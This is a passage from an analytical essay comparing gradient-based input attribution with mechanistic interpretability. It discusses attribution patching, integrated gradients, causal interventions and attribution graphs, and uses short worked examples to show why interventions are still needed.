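On the opposing view, mechanistic researchers use gradient scores to decide where to look, then test what they find with interventions. Nanda presented attribution patching this way from the start, as an exploratory technique for generating hypotheses rather than confirming them. Nanda's post recommends stricter tests for confirmation, including causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the model's behaviour should persist.

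Nanda also warns that attribution patching is badly suited to studying how several components work together, because it estimates the effect of each one with everything else fixed. A circuit is supposed to explain how components work together, so a list of individual scores cannot be the final result. Three years later, Zhang and Wang describe the same division of labour, in which researchers search the whole model with approximations that need little compute and reserve direct interventions for a short list of components.

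A calculation shows why the interventions matter. Suppose two components, a and b, are both 0 on the corrupted run and 1 on the clean run, and integrated gradients moves them together. The table compares three metrics that each rise from 0 to 1.

| Metric | How a and b combine | Scores of a and b | Metric after resetting a to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | both are necessary | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| (a + b)/2 | each adds half | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 |
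| min(a + b, 1) | either is enough | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |

The scores are identical and satisfy the completeness axiom in every case, but the computations differ. Patching *a* alone can tell them apart.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), counts an analysis as mechanistic if it both examines the model's internals and uses interventions, such as ablation or patching, to support causal claims. The survey excludes input attribution because it identifies which inputs matter but not the computation that connects them to the output. It adds that methods outside the definition can still supply targets for interventions, as gradient scores do in a circuit search.

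The causal criterion separates the traditions less clearly than it seems to. Occlusion is an intervention on the input, and a gradient gives the effect of a very small intervention. Barez and colleagues accept that ablating the pixels an attribution method highlights can test a causal claim about those pixels. The criterion about internals is therefore the main reason input attribution is excluded, and gradient scores for heads or neurons meet that criterion. The survey classes integrated gradients as input attribution, which it discusses only briefly, but lists EAP-IG among circuit discovery methods. Barez and colleagues concede that attribution methods "begin to overlap" with mechanistic ones when researchers apply them to internal representations.

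Zhang and colleagues report a milder argument for separation, which is that feature, data and component attribution developed independently, with their own motives and best practices, and may continue to benefit from doing so. On this view, keeping the areas separate also makes it easier to compare a method with its neighbours, for example feature attribution with models designed to be interpretable, and component attribution with pruning. They reply that this view doesn't strongly oppose theirs and that unification can still suggest new research. They name nobody who holds this view, so their summary may not be the best version of the argument.

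### A boundary that was never firm

Long before 2023, researchers were using gradients to score internal units so that they could prune networks, explain image classifiers and find neurons associated with particular facts. Because the technique was never used only to score inputs, there were probably never two distinct traditions to merge or borrow from each other.

A 2014 paper by Zeiler and Fergus is hard to assign to either tradition. They covered parts of an image with grey squares and measured how the prediction changed, a method called occlusion that Zhang and colleagues credit them with pioneering. They also examined what the filters inside an image classifier had learned, and Barez and colleagues include them in a history of mechanistic interpretability that goes back to 1986 research on how networks represent concepts.

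Williams and colleagues place mechanistic interpretability inside explainable AI. Some research in that field tries to build models that people can understand, and some tries to explain existing models, either to non-specialists or to theorists. Mechanistic interpretability belongs with the work that explains existing models to theorists. It differs from the rest of that work by searching for mechanisms, meaning parts and activities organised to produce some behaviour. Williams and colleagues also apply the label to earlier work on language and vision, and to older explainable AI research with the same aim.

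Moshkovitz and colleagues likewise list feature attribution and mechanistic interpretability as two kinds of post-hoc explanation, which means explaining a model after it is trained.

None of these groups claims that the boundary was never firm, and their broad use of the labels is weak evidence for that conclusion, because labels applied in hindsight reveal little about how people worked at the time. The techniques crossed the boundary early, but the communities remained fairly separate. Barez and colleagues say that early studies of networks' internals in language and vision often proceeded as separate lines of research, even when the questions and techniques were similar. Among the first papers to test attribution patching on language models, two of the main ones did not cite integrated gradients, conductance or LRP. They probably would have if the boundary had made no difference.

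### The four conditions

The two traditions share a question at one stage. Asking which words mattered to an output is much like asking which attention heads mattered, as a circuit search must. Mechanistic researchers then usually want to know what the heads do. Respondents to the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues had more practical aims. About 59 per cent wanted to understand patterns in data, the same share to increase trust, and 53 per cent to debug a model. Feature attribution was their most popular type of method, used by 71 per cent. A description of the model's computation might help with these aims, but none obviously requires one.

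Zhang and colleagues give an example in which feature attribution gives no sign that a model relies on sensitive features, but component attribution finds neurons that encode biased patterns. They use it to argue that researchers should combine the methods. The example also suggests that the methods measure different things, since otherwise one of the results would be wrong.

Some tests in mechanistic interpretability allow researchers to stop at a ranking. For example, a method can score well on the circuit track of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark by finding the right edges, even if nobody can say what the components do. If researchers often stopped there, "borrowing" would be a poor description of how they use gradient attribution.

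The two traditions differ more in their questions than in the objects they explain. A token's embedding is both an input feature and the network's first activation, so a graph that includes embeddings can trace an output back to particular words. By this measure, the traditions would have merged if researchers regularly explained an output through both the input words and the internal steps that lead from them to it. The main obstacle is that learned features, unlike pixels and words, depend on a dictionary that researchers have trained.

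Zhang and colleagues point out that researchers test all three types of attribution by removing or changing the highest-scoring items and measuring the effect. Deletion tests on pixels and ablation tests on circuits both work this way. But researchers in the two traditions can judge the same method by different standards. Integrated gradients became popular for inputs partly because it satisfies axioms such as completeness. Zhang and Wang instead treat it as the most accurate available estimate because it converges on the exact effect of patching a head when only that head's activation moves along the path.

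The evidence is mixed. Ge et al. and Arora et al. proved completeness for their circuit methods, so some mechanistic researchers value the axiom. But they also tested their circuits by ablation, which suggests that they did not consider the axiom sufficient.

Researchers within each tradition disagree among themselves, which makes the traditions harder to compare. Moshkovitz and colleagues want researchers to agree on clearer definitions and evaluations across explainable AI, including mechanistic interpretability. But they mainly criticize methods claimed to be useful to particular people, not research on models' internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. Much circuit research has that goal, so their call for agreement applies less to it.

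Of the 617 conference papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues classified, about 19 per cent concerned mechanistic interpretability and 18 per cent concerned feature attribution or saliency maps. A paper could belong to both groups. Another 31 per cent concerned explanations based on concepts, a category that includes sparse autoencoders. Papers from both traditions appeared at the same three conferences in 2023 and 2024, which is some evidence of a common literature but does not show that researchers in one tradition read the other's work. Citations are better evidence of that, and they have changed. The papers on RelP and on neuron circuits in Llama cite both integrated gradients and LRP, which the earlier tests of attribution patching did not.

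Calls for unity also come partly from the same people. Zhang and Lakkaraju, two of the four researchers who proposed the unified view, also co-wrote the Moshkovitz et al. paper, so the agreement between the two papers is not independent evidence that the wider field is coming together.

If the traditions were only sharing tools, the tools would mostly move from input attribution into circuit research. The LRP researchers who began looking for circuits do not fit this pattern, because they took up a mechanistic question as well as supplying a tool. However, one group's change of direction is not enough to show whether the traditions are merging or sharing tools. The case for a merger would be stronger if other attribution groups made similar moves, or if studies of input attribution used circuits to check whether a heatmap was right.

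### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs fit least well with the view that the traditions are only sharing tools. In a typical circuit search, a researcher could discard the gradient scores once exact patches had confirmed the important components. The edges of an attribution graph are themselves attribution scores, such as a contribution of 1.5 from a "Digital" feature to a feature for words beginning with D. Without the scores, only a list of unconnected active features would remain.

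The edges are also unusual as scores because, in the linear replacement model, a gradient score and an intervention give the same direct effect on a feature's pre-activation. Barez and colleagues also say that these edges differ from the scores in edge attribution patching, which compares a clean prompt with a corrupted one.

Supporters of the merger view could point out that these graphs use gradient times input to explain how a model reaches an answer, the question mechanistic researchers care about most. This extends the case made by Zhang and colleagues, who do not discuss attribution graphs in their paper's main argument. It also goes further than their table, where the methods for internal components score a component or connection by its effect on the model's output. An edge in an attribution graph can instead measure one feature's effect on another, and someone can follow such edges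 from the words of the prompt through several intermediate steps to the answer.

Supporters of borrowing could reply that the exact match holds only in the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues treated their graphs as hypotheses and tested them by changing features in the original model. An untested graph would seem to meet Barez and colleagues' requirement to examine internals but not their requirement to intervene. Barez and colleagues do not apply their criteria in this way, and they discuss the graphs as a method of circuit discovery.

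How people use the graphs may therefore matter more than how they compute them. Barez and colleagues note that platforms such as Neuronpedia offer interactive versions. A user who generates a graph there, reads the feature labels and accepts the explanation they suggest without testing it is using the graph much as people use heatmaps, while a researcher who discards that explanation when an intervention fails to support it is treating the graph as a hypothesis.

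Interventions would still be useful even with a perfect replacement model, because an attribution graph doesn't always show whether a feature needs all of its sources. Suppose two source features each contribute 1 to a target feature, giving it a pre-activation of 2. If the target's threshold is 1.5, removing either source switches it off. If the threshold is 0.5, either source is enough, and removing one leaves the target active at 1. The graph has the same nodes and edge weights in both cases, because the edges record each source's contribution to the pre-activation but not the threshold. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to look up the threshold in the transcoder's weights or remove one source and check whether the target stays active.
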